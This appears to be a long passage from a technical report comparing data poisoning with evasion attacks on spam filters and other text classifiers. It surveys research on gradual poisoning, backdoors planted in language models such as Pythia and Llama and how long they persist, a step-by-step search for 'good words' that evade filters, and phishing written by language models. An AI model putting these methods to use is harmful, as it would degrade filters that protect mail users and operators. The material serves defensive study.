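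Another option is to remove the stored point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety in the window. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with a window of 100 points and 500 attack points. The displacement still grew linearly, and faster when the data had more features. With many features, this rule was even less secure than random removal. Text classifiers often have thousands of features, so the rule would be a poor choice for them.

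### If other people's data keep arriving

In the cases so far, the attacker sends all the new data. On a busy mail server, most new messages come from other people, which changes the result more than the choice of window does.

Let v be the attacker's share of the arriving points. A poisoned point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. A clean point lies at the original centre on average, so it pulls the current centre back by D/n. The pull gets stronger as the displacement grows, until it balances the attacker's push. This happens when v = (1 − v)·D, or

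D = v/(1 − v)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value. Kloft and Laskov also calculated how quickly the centre approaches it. After i arrivals, clean and poisoned together, the expected displacement is

[1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i] · v/(1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With a window of 10,000, the centre moves 99% of that distance after about 48,500 arrivals, of which about 2,400 are the attacker's. The samples the attacker sends after that mostly just hold the centre in place. To move the centre by one radius, the attacker must supply half of all arriving data, and to move it by three radii, the attacker must supply three-quarters.

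If the operator keeps all the data, the same balance applies, so the ceiling is the same, but the centre approaches it much more slowly. Getting 99% of the way would take about 1.3 million arrivals. Whether a distant target is reachable then depends on the attacker's share of the data and hardly at all on the number of attack points. Kearns and Li's limit from the previous section has the same form, although it applies to an error rate rather than a distance.

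The ceiling depends on the detector continuing to accept clean points. As the ball moves, clean points on the far side may fall outside it, and the detector then stops training on them. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker can move it faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that returns to a safe state and stops updating if it rejects more than a fraction α of clean inputs. The ceiling is then

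(v + α·(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)·(1 − α))

With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. (How an operator could enforce a limit on v is a matter for the section on defences.)

### How far attackers need to move the centre

A real attack may need a displacement much smaller than one to three radii. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of exploit. They represented each request by its three-character sequences, much like one of the email representations described at the start. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal region.

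At such short distances, keeping all the data hardly helps the operator. With 10,000 clean points, a displacement of 0.18 radii takes about 1,970 attack points if the operator keeps everything and 1,800 if the operator uses a fixed window and removes points at random. The exponential growth only matters at larger displacements. A spammer whose advert already looks much like ordinary mail would need a similarly small displacement.

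In one experiment, the detector started with 250 stored requests. Each new request replaced the most similar stored one, and all the new requests were attacks. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original number, or about 88 requests, before the detector accepted the exploit.

The attacker's share of the traffic was a more serious obstacle. The formula implies that it would have to be between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Fifteen percent of a busy site's traffic would be a lot to generate.

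The attacker also had to turn points in feature space into real requests. Kloft and Laskov did this by joining pieces of ordinary requests, which made the attack requests long and conspicuous. They suggested hiding the added material in a part of the request that servers are supposed to ignore. Spammers can similarly add text that the recipient doesn't see.

### Gradual poisoning over several weeks

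If an attacker sends too much unusual data at once, the detector may reject it or the operator may notice. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies the poisoning of a detector for attacks on computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in data, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can first add irregular junk traffic to that route. After retraining, the detector treats large swings there as normal.

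The group tested this on traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes. Before poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of attacks. Poisoning a single training period by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the junk traffic by 5% each week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

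In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker increases the junk traffic gradually. Nelson compared schedules in which it grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

This is good evidence that retraining can help a patient attacker. But the experiments measured traffic volume, which doesn't convert into a number of texts. They also tested a detector that learns without labels, and a text classifier trained on labelled data may not force the attacker to go slowly.

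### When the labels come from outside

The attacker has to poison the centroid detector in small steps because the detector filters its own training data. A spammer faces a similar limit when a spam filter trains on its own predictions. If a moderator or user supplies the labels instead, the poisoned samples don't have to look normal to the current filter.

The toy filter from earlier shows the difference. It adds 2 points for each "free", subtracts 3 for each "meeting", and blocks anything above 1.5. An attacker wants it to deliver an advert that contains "free" once, which scores 2. If the filter trains on its own verdicts, sending the advert backfires, because the filter labels it spam and raises the weight of "free". Instead, the attacker sends emails with "free" twice and "meeting" once. These score 1, so the filter accepts them, labels them as legitimate and lowers the weight of "free"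 a little.

With the step size of 0.1 used before, six of these emails put the advert almost exactly on the decision boundary, and a seventh gets it delivered. Each email moves the boundary less than the one before, because each update makes the filter rate such emails as more likely to be legitimate.

Suppose the attacker controls the label, for instance through the "not spam" button. A single email that contains "free" ten times and is labelled as legitimate lowers the weight of "free" from 2 to 1, and the advert is delivered immediately. The weight drops this much because the filter had given the email a probability of spam close to 1, so its error was close to the maximum. An equally extreme point would have had no effect on the centroid detector.

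The attack on SpamBayes with lists of everyday words belongs with the second case, because however odd those emails looked, users would give them the label the attacker wanted. An attacker who can rely on getting that label has no reason to spread the attack over many rounds, except to avoid notice.

### How fast an online classifier can be moved

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved a result of this kind for logistic regression that updates on one example at a time. Their attacker has a set of target weights in mind and adds poisoned examples after the clean ones. If the operator limits only the overall size of an example's features, the attacker can bring the weights within a distance ε of the target using about

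C · ln(λ/ε)

examples, where λ is the length of the target weight vector and C is a constant that is larger when the operator allows only small features. The number grows so slowly because the attacker can design each example to close a share of the remaining gap. If every example closed 5% of it, for instance, 90 examples would close 99% of the gap and 135 would close 99.9%.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula. The classifier discards each example after training on it, so a long clean history is no protection in itself. Protection depends on the step size, which is how far one example can move the weights. A centroid detector takes smaller and smaller steps if it keeps all its data, but not if it uses a fixed window, so the attacker's progress slows down only in the first case.

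An attack can also be impossible when the attacker doesn't control the labels. Each update pushes the weights in the direction of the example's features if the label is "toxic" and in the opposite direction if it is "not toxic", and these pushes add up. If moderators label every comment that contains a certain slur as toxic, comments can only push the slur's weight up, and no number of them will bring it down. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved more generally that some targets take only a few examples while others can't be reached with any number, depending on how the person or program assigning the labels treats the attacker's texts.

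An attacker with a fixed share of the data can also do much more damage than the centroid theorem suggests. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared two artificial tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The first task has a single feature, and each clean example contains everything the classifier needs to learn. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. When there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one of them, as in the second task, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

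The difference arises because a poisoned example can change all 10,000 weights slightly, while a clean example corrects only one. Text is closer to the second task because a normal email contains only a small part of the vocabulary, but an attack email can contain most of it.

### Experiments on online text classifiers

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) tested attacks on a logistic regression classifier that updated after every example. One of their datasets was Spambase, a public collection of emails represented by numerical features. Each stream had 400 examples, and the classifier started with weights trained on separate clean data. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could replace some of its examples.

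The study compared an attacker who cared only about the final classifier with one who wanted to cause as many errors as possible throughout retraining. Attacks that took the order of the data into account did better than both simply reversing labels and an attack designed for ordinary training.

The best time to attack depended on how the step size changed. If it stayed constant or shrank slowly, an attacker targeting the final classifier did best by poisoning the end of the stream, because later examples overwrite the effect of earlier ones. If it shrank quickly, poisoning the beginning worked best, and the classifier was more vulnerable overall. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest this is because such a classifier depends heavily on its first few examples.

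This qualifies the encouraging result about keeping all the data, because the centroid detector had 10,000 clean points before the attack began. Small updates protect a classifier that has already learned from clean data, but they also preserve the influence of an attacker who was there from the start.

In 2019, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested poisoning attacks on four datasets, including IMDB film reviews. In the most realistic version, the classifier started untrained and received 1,000 examples. The attacker supplied 100 of them, at random positions, and knew only what had arrived so far. The film reviews had the highest error rate of the four datasets. With weak defences, the attack could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. But on an easy medical dataset with nine features, clean examples quickly undid the damage.

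The results on reviews are the more useful ones for text, but the attacker had an advantage that a real attacker would lack. The classifier's input for each review was 100 numbers computed from the text, and the attacker chose these numbers directly instead of writing a review that would produce them.

### Weekly retraining on an archive or a window

None of these text experiments compares retraining on an archive with retraining on a sliding window over many weekly rounds. The SpamBayes formula gives some idea of what would happen to a single word.

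Suppose 1,000 clean emails arrive each week, half of them spam, and a common word occurs in 10% of the legitimate emails and 1% of the spam. An attacker adds 10 emails a week that contain the word, and users label them as spam. With a four-week window, the word's score rises from 0.09 to 0.23 in four weeks and then stays there. If the operator instead adds the new mail to an archive of 10,000 clean emails, the score is only 0.17 after ten weeks and keeps rising slowly toward 0.23.

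As with the centroid detector, a constant share of the data produces a limited shift, and the archive only delays it. To turn this word into evidence of spam, the attacker must send about 83 emails a week, or 7.6% of all mail, the same share as in a single round. The limit is much higher for a rarer word. If the word occurs in 0.1% of legitimate emails and in no clean spam, 10 attack emails a week are enough to raise its score to 0.95 within the four-week window.

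An archive may help an attacker plant a backdoor, because backdoors seem to depend more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data. If a site receives 1,000 comments a week and an attacker writes one of them, a four-week window never holds more than four poisoned comments, but an archive holds 50 after 50 weeks. Wallace and colleagues needed 50 to plant a backdoor in their sentiment classifier. In the archive, those 50 make up about 0.1% of the data, slightly more than in that experiment.

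## Does the damage last after the attacker stops?

How long the damage lasts depends mostly on what the operator does with old data. Retraining on a sliding window drops the poisoned texts after a few weeks. Retraining on a full archive keeps them permanently, though their share of the training data shrinks as clean texts are added. A classifier that updates incrementally keeps no texts, but the poisoned ones may continue to affect its weights.

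### Archive and window

Suppose a spam filter starts with no data and receives 10,000 emails a week. For the first ten weeks, 100 of each week's emails come from an attacker and are added to the training data labeled as spam. Then the attacker stops. If the filter trains on every email received so far, 1,000 of its 100,000 training emails are poisoned at the end of week 10, or 1%. That fraction falls only as new emails arrive, to 0.5% in week 20 and 0.2% in week 50, and each halving takes twice as long as the one before. If the filter trains only on the last four weeks of email, the fraction is also 1% in week 10, but it reaches zero in week 14.

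The effect on the filter's verdicts can last longer than these fractions suggest. The table tracks a word that appears in 0.1% of legitimate emails, no clean spam and every attack email. Half of the clean mail is spam, and the scores come from the SpamBayes formula.

| End of week | Poison fraction, everything kept | Word's score, everything kept | Poison fraction, four-week window | Word's score, four-week window |
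|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.83% | 0.94 | 0.5% | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.71% | 0.93 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.91 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the archive, the word counts as evidence of spam until week 133, more than two years after the last attack email. It doesn't count as evidence of legitimate mail again until about week 300. A common word, found in 10% of legitimate emails and 1% of spam, is affected much less. The attack raises its score from 0.09 to 0.23, and by week 50 the score has fallen to 0.12.

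A word that never appears in later mail, such as a backdoor's made-up trigger, doesn't recover in an archive at all.

Attackers can shift a windowed learner with fewer samples, as the previous section showed, but it also recovers sooner, so they have to keep sending them. Keeping the rare word above 0.6 in the four-week window takes about eight attack emails a week, or a little over 1,000 by week 133. An attacker on the archive needs about the same total but can send it all in the first ten weeks. If the operator discovers the attack in week 11 and blocks the sender, only the filter trained on the four-week window soon recovers.

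The same trade-off applies to the centroid detector, provided it still accepts clean points. If it keeps every point and holds N when the attack ends, halving the displacement takes N more clean points, and cutting it to a tenth takes 9N. If it keeps a window of n points and removes one at random for each new point, the same reductions take about 0.7n and 2.3n. If it removes the oldest point instead, the displacement is gone after n clean points.

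### When only the weights remain

With incremental updates, there is no stored training set in which new clean samples could dilute the poisoned ones. In the toy filter from earlier, two attack emails raised the weight of "meeting" from −3 to −2.6, and the filter began to block a colleague's email. The operator has already discarded both attack emails, so deleting them can't undo the change. The weight will move back only when new legitimate emails contain "meeting". Regularisation doesn't help here, because it pulls weights towards zero and this one should be −3. It would slowly erase the weight of a made-up trigger word, which should be zero.

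Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed how poison affects a model that learns from one batch of data after another. In each round the model trains only on the new data, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's weights. In the simplest case there is a single weight, and its error e (the distance from the correct value) changes like this:

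e(t) = c·e(t − 1) + (1 − c)·(noise + poison)

A stronger penalty brings c closer to 1, so the attack moves the weight less but the weight also recovers more slowly. Suppose the attacker shifts the data by Δ in each of ten rounds and then stops. With c = 0.5, the error rises to almost Δ and then halves every round. With c = 0.9, it rises to only 0.65Δ but takes about seven rounds to halve. If the operator sets c to 1 − 1/t in round t, every round counts equally and the model behaves like one trained on an archive.

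Hu and Duan's main result is that no penalty of this kind can guarantee that the error will shrink to zero if the attacker poisons a constant share of the rounds and pushes in a consistent direction. In their proof's example, the attacker shifts every round by Δ. The error then settles at Δ, unless the model learns so little from new data that it never corrects its initial error. The operator can't tell a steady push from a genuine change in the data.

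The outlook is better if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of rounds, K, and then stops. Hu and Duan add a check that compares the last two updates after cancelling the influence of earlier ones. If the result is far outside the normal range, the operator discards both updates and restores the previous weights. After T rounds, the expected squared error is then at most on the order of K²/T, even if the attacker can change the data in the poisoned rounds without limit. Poisoning 20 rounds instead of 10 makes this bound four times as large, so it takes four times as many rounds to fall to the same level.

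The guarantee covers linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a category, and an attacker who alters only the labels. K is the number of poisoned rounds, so the theory doesn't give the number of poisoned texts. The negative result applies to a spammer who sends 100 emails every week, because every round is poisoned, but the lasting error may be tiny if 100 emails barely change the week's data.

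Hu and Duan experimented with image classifiers over 100 rounds, 10 of them poisoned. The check caught every poisoned round, and in the test with a pretrained model it kept accuracy close to the level without an attack. A replay method, which mixes stored clean examples from earlier rounds into each update, withstood these occasional attacks better than a method that relies on a penalty alone, but it did worse under constant attack. Hu and Duan leave the theory of replay methods to future work.

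### How long backdoors survive clean training

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the language model Pythia, poisoning it until a trigger made it switch to German almost every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, or about 1.7 million samples. The attack's success rate fell, but slowly.

Souly and colleagues found that how fast a backdoor weakened after the poisoning stopped depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried three mixtures, which differed in how often a batch contained poison and how much it contained. All three gave near-perfect success at first. One backdoor then weakened faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three cases, they drew no general rule.

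In another run, Pythia trained on five batches of pure poison near the end of its training and then on clean text. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text. Clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon became rare while the real trigger still often worked.

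In fine-tuning, by contrast, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero when Souly and colleagues trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless questions with ordinary answers. This happened however many poisoned examples they used. The same kind of harmless data gave hardly any protection when they mixed the poisoned examples evenly into it.

This difference could matter a lot for a classifier built on a language model. If the operator continues from last week's weights, the model trains on clean data after the poison. Shuffling the whole archive and fine-tuning afresh each week instead spreads the old poison through the training data again, which was the most effective arrangement for poisoning in these tests. The 1,000 emails in the archive might therefore recreate the backdoor every week, even in week 50. This is an inference from models that generate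 text, and it needs testing on a classifier.

Clean examples weaken a backdoor much faster if they contradict what the attacker taught. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 examples, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these clean examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and with 100 or more its success rate dropped below 30%. The clean examples didn't contain the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that the backdoor made the model produce German.

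More evidence on decay comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data. An attacker can submit a doctored update, which is more powerful than injecting texts. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single such update raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, but it then gradually declined. The paper suggests that honest updates overwrite a backdoor sooner if its trigger resembles the other participants' data. That would fit the SpamBayes arithmetic, in which common words recover but unseen words don't.

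*Neurotoxin* (2022), whose tests included sentiment classification, defines a backdoor's lifespan as the time until its accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoor accuracy was at least 50% for 4 to 10 rounds after continuous injection ended and for 1 to 3 rounds after sparse injection ended. It was at least 25% for 272 to 387 rounds, with no consistent advantage for either kind of injection.

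An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors lost their effect as a model learned from new kinds of data, because its parameters changed. One of the paper's own attacks avoided this by placing the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested an image generator, so its results are a useful comparison but not direct evidence about text classifiers. It used 500 poisoned images with captions to make the model draw the wrong thing when asked for a particular object or style. After further training on 200,000 clean images, the model still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time. The clean images were chosen at random, and even a subject as common as "dog" appears in only about 0.1% of the captions in a similar collection. At that rate, about 200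 of the clean images could help correct a model poisoned on "dog".

### When mistakes feed back into training

After an attack, the damage can grow if the classifier trains on its own errors, or shrink if users correct them. In the toy example, the colleague's email now scores +0.1, just on the spam side of zero. If the filter trains on its own verdict, it labels the email as spam, and the next identical email scores +0.4. If the recipient finds the email and marks it as "not spam", the next one scores −0.2 and reaches the inbox.

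A centroid detector can get stuck in the same way, because it doesn't train on the clean points it rejects. Once an attacker has moved its centre by two radii, it rejects practically all clean points.

In self-training, a model trains on labels it has assigned itself. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) describes how a confident but wrong label stays in the training data and amplifies the error in later rounds. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, mentions the "snowball effects" of such mistakes.

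The clearest case in practice, the Android malware detector DroidEvolver, involved no attacker. It updated itself on its own labels to avoid the cost of human ones. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, after removing biases from the original experiments, such as an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. According to *ADAPT* (2025), the detector then poisoned itself, and its performance dropped suddenly and severely. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it learned only from its own labels.

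Self-training doesn't always make a model worse. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) argues that a model can become more accurate by retraining on its own predicted labels. This is plausible when the model is usually right, because its predictions can then correct occasional errors in the labels it was given. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) suggests that well-designed self-training may make an image classifier rely less on a trigger.

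A spam filter with a backdoor is a harder case, because the attacker keeps sending mail. The filter labels each advert containing the trigger as legitimate, delivers it to the inbox, and is then retrained on it. The attacker therefore replaces the poisoned emails that drop out of a sliding training window just by using the backdoor.

Users can break this cycle only if their labels are accurate enough. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) point out that spam filters' near-perfect results in public tests depended on perfectly accurate labels. Real users make mistakes, contradict each other and sometimes lie, and Sculley and Cormack found that such feedback can harm filters.

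The harm depends on the balance of reliable and unreliable users. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) tested text classifiers that retrain periodically on feedback from a small team. One unreliable user made almost no difference. With four unreliable users and one reliable one, a classifier that used everyone's feedback did much worse on Reuters news articles than one that ignored the unreliable users. The unreliable users gave noisy labels, and a group that all pushed in one direction would probably do more damage.

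Users are also more likely to report some errors than others. They see an advert in their inbox and can report it, but they may never look in the spam folder for a missing invoice. Feedback therefore probably repairs the damage from an integrity attack sooner than the damage from an availability attack.

Even when users correct the filter, undoing the damage may take many corrections. In the earlier example, 100 attack emails raised the score of the supplier's name to 0.95 in an archive of 10,000. If nothing else changes, users have to rescue 62 of the supplier's emails before the filter starts to ignore the name, and 147 before the name counts as evidence of legitimate mail again. At one email a month, the first 62 would take about five years. If the operator could find the 100 attack emails, deleting them from the archive would restore the score at once.

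A neural classifier has no separate counts to subtract, so the operator has to retrain it without the poison or try to reverse the poison's effect on its weights. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) took the second approach with text-summarisation models. It looked for the training examples whose influence looked most suspicious and adjusted the weights to fit those examples worse. This undid about 85% of the change in behaviour when 5% to 20% of the training data was poisoned.

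## Why does poisoning usually cost more than evasion?

Poisoning usually takes more effort than evasion because the attacker has to outweigh other people's data before gaining anything, while an evading spammer only has to change the message. The SpamBayes formulas can be used to compare the two attacks on the same filter with the same aim.

Suppose a filter learns from an archive of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. An advert has ten informative words, each found in 10% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail. Each word scores 0.91, so the filter blocks the advert. To evade the filter, the spammer adds words found in 10% of the legitimate mail and 1% of the spam. About 20 of these words bring the advert's score below 0.15, and it reaches the inbox.

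A poisoner leaves the advert unchanged and sends other emails that contain its ten words and enter the training data as legitimate. The filter delivers the advert after about 1,300 of these emails. With an archive of 100,000 emails, the poisoner would need about 13,000, whereas the evading spammer would still need only 20 words.

The gap between poisoning and evasion depends on how many of the filter's training emails contain the advert's words. If each word had appeared in only five spam emails and no legitimate ones, about a dozen poisoned emails would be enough to get the advert through. But spammers send adverts in bulk, so the training data soon includes many spam emails with those words, and it takes more poisoned emails to outweigh them.

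The attacks also differ in other ways that affect their cost:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Texts needed in the example | The advert itself, with about 20 extra words | About 1,300 emails, then the advert |
| Knowledge needed | Some words that the filter associates with ordinary mail | The advert's own words, and how emails enter the training data |
| Control of labels | None | The emails must get the "legitimate" label |
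| Delay | None | Until the next retraining round |
| Feedback | A test account shows the verdict on each attempt | None before retraining, and unclear afterwards |
| Other people's data | No effect until the filter is retrained | Dilute the poison from the start |
| Exposure to detection | Recipients see the message and may report it | The operator can find the emails in the archive long after they arrived |

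Poisoning is hard to improve by trial and error because the attacker gets little feedback. A spammer trying to evade a filter can test hundreds of versions of a message in a day and keep the best. A poisoner gets one result per retraining round, and if the advert then gets through, other mail in that round's training data may be the reason.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how an attacker with limited knowledge can train a substitute classifier on similar data and practise attacks on it, which helps with both evasion and poisoning. But a poisoner can't learn from the substitute which emails the real operator will train on or how users will label them.

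### How many words it took to evade early spam filters

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the most detailed figures on the effort evasion requires. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on about 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which counts words much as SpamBayes does, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. They then calculated how many "good" words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

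A spammer with no access to the filter can guess which words will get spam past it by picking ones that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. With the best choice of English texts, this took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A poor choice took many more words, as with the list from Reuters news articles, which was the best against naive Bayes but took 735 words against maximum entropy.

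A spammer who has an account behind the filter can find better words by sending test emails:

1. Take one legitimate message and one spam message, and change the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that is only just on the spam side of the decision boundary.
2. Add a single dictionary word to this message and send it.
3. If the filter now delivers the message, add the word to the list of good words.
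4. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

A slower version of the search also ranks the good words, by checking which of them can cancel out a strongly spam-like word. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test emails in brackets:

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
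| Taking the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Looking for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to evade with test emails because it gave some words very large weights. Stronger regularisation increased the number of words needed by 60% to 100%. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which few operators would accept. When Lowd and Meek lowered that rate to 5%, the filters became more vulnerable, so these word counts may be too high for a filter in normal use.

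Evasion also takes a fixed amount of work if the spammer uses test emails. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for a spammer trying to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested evasion on SpamBayes after training it on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails. They added random words to one very short spam email, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. With 100 words from a list of common English words, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate, and with 200 it labelled all 1,000 as legitimate. Words drawn from a whole dictionary worked less well, and 400 of them got 858 versions through.

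Tony Meyer, one of SpamBayes' developers, repeated the test and reported in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004) that adding 100 common words got 781 of 1,000 versions labelled as legitimate. His copy of the unaltered spam was easy to disguise because it scored only 0.93, just above the 0.9 cut-off. Graham-Cumming criticised the original test because its messages had minimal headers, which left SpamBayes with less evidence than usual.

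Other filters were harder to evade. CRM114, which Wittel and Wu also tested, caught every version with either word list. In an earlier experiment by Graham-Cumming, random words got only 0.04% of the spam delivered, and he had to send 10,000 emails to a single user to find words that worked. A list of words that evades one filter with little effort may therefore be useless against another.

### Rewriting messages with language models

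Spammers can now have a language model write or reword the message, which avoids the conspicuous list of extra words. Researchers at Teesside University tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o on three mail services. About 10% got past Yahoo's filter, 86% past Gmail's and 96% past Outlook's. The model wrote these emails from scratch, so the test didn't measure how much rewording an existing message helps. Mail services also evaluate the sender, which may explain part of the difference between them.

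*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) did test rewording and found that accuracy fell for every detector it tried, including Gmail's filter and SpamAssassin.

Some detectors do much better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 model-written phishing emails, despite training only on older phishing and ordinary mail. (The F1 score combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more than 600 phishing emails tailored to British members of parliament, for less than a cent each.

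Rewording a message may not make it less persuasive. *SoK*, a survey of model-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), cites an industry report in which up to 54% of recipients clicked on AI-assisted phishing, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. This is weak evidence, because the campaigns probably differed in more than their wording. But if it is even roughly right, evasion has largely lost its old drawback, which was that disguising an advert made it less persuasive.

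### When a one-off cost pays for itself

Wittel and Wu thought spammers would adopt a new method only if they expected to gain more than it cost them in effort. For poisoning, most of that effort comes first. If the poisoning costs F, evasion costs e per message, and sending a message after successful poisoning costs p, the attacker breaks even after

F / (e − p)

messages.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 12,500 submissions in the earlier comment-site example costs the attacker one unit, so poisoning the filter costs 12,500 units. If the attacker then saves 0.5 units per message by not having to disguise it, they recover the cost of poisoning after 25,000 messages.

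Poisoning breaks even only if its effect lasts long enough. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages a week needs it to last 25 weeks. If the operator retrains on a four-week window, the poisoned samples drop out after four weeks, having saved the attacker at most 2,000 units. The attacker would make a net saving only by sending more than 25,000 messages every four weeks and repeating the poisoning each time.

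The poisoning may also fail, and the attacker then still has to evade the classifier. If it has a 50% chance of working, the expected saving is 0.25 units per message, and the attacker needs 50,000 messages to break even on average. Easier evasion also raises the break-even point. If a language model reduces the saving from 0.5 to 0.05 units per message, the attacker needs 250,000 messages, even if the poisoning is certain to work.

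Poisoning is more attractive if evasion tricks stop working quickly. Suppose each weekly retraining makes the spammer's list of good words useless, and finding a new list takes 4,262 test emails, as it did against Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. After three weeks, the spammer has sent more test emails than the 12,500 submissions the poisoning needed. A large spammer facing a frequently retrained filter might then prefer poisoning, but only if the poisoning still works after the retraining that makes the word lists useless.

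Whether poisoning takes more effort than evasion therefore depends on the circumstances. It does for attackers who send few messages, whose poison soon loses its effect, or who can disguise messages easily. Nobody seems to have measured the effort both attacks take on the same working filter, so the claim rests on separate experiments and on arithmetic of this kind.

### When poisoning is cheaper, or the only option

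Poisoning can take fewer emails than evasion when it creates a lasting backdoor. In the earlier SpamBayes illustration, ten harmless emails with 25 made-up words in each were enough to create one, whatever the size of the archive. For evasion, the Lowd and Meek search for good words that used the fewest test emails needed about 3,000.

In both evasion and poisoning, the spammer adds a couple of dozen words to each advert. An evading spammer has to find words that the filter already counts as evidence of legitimate mail, while a poisoner makes up words and trains the filter to count them that way. Other spammers don't know the made-up words, so they can't make them ineffective by overusing them.

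The backdoor lasts only until the filter learns that the trigger now appears in spam. Once users start marking the adverts as spam, each corrected email counts against the made-up words, and ten planted emails are soon outnumbered. A backdoor is therefore most valuable for a few important messages, such as phishing emails to chosen people, who may never report them. An attacker who needs only a few messages delivered may still find evasion easy enough, unless a single failure would raise the alarm.

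Neural classifiers need more poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues used 50 against their sentiment classifier. At the comment site's rate of one poisoned example per 125 submissions, that would take 6,250 submissions. This is half as many as in the break-even example, so the attacker would have to send 12,500 messages instead of 25,000 to break even.

Evasion is no use to an attacker who wants to block other people's mail, because the attacker doesn't write those messages and so can't change them. Huang and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous business owner who wants a competitor's filter to block orders from customers. The dictionary and focused attacks could each do this with about a hundred emails. Such an attacker only has to decide whether the competitor's lost orders are worth the effort of poisoning the filter.

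The same applies to any text that the attacker can't edit but wants the classifier to judge differently, such as an article on someone else's website.

### What retraining does to each attack

Retraining makes evasion tricks stop working. Lowd and Meek tested this by adding up to 100 good words to each spam message, stopping once it got past the filter. Before retraining, the added words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% or 87% for the naive Bayes filter, depending on how they chose the words, and left the maximum entropy filter blocking almost none.

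They then added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam among them disguised in the same way, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, with a difference of less than 1.5% in every case.

The attacker in this test kept using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that an operator could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They called the experiment preliminary, but retraining was the only defence they found effective.

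To block spam disguised with common words, the operator has to retrain on the disguised messages themselves. Wittel and Wu instead trained SpamBayes on the original, undisguised spam. With 100 common words added, 735 of the 1,000 versions still got through, compared with 943 before that training. With 200 words added, all of them got through. The original message contained none of the added words, so training on it couldn't make them less useful to the attacker.

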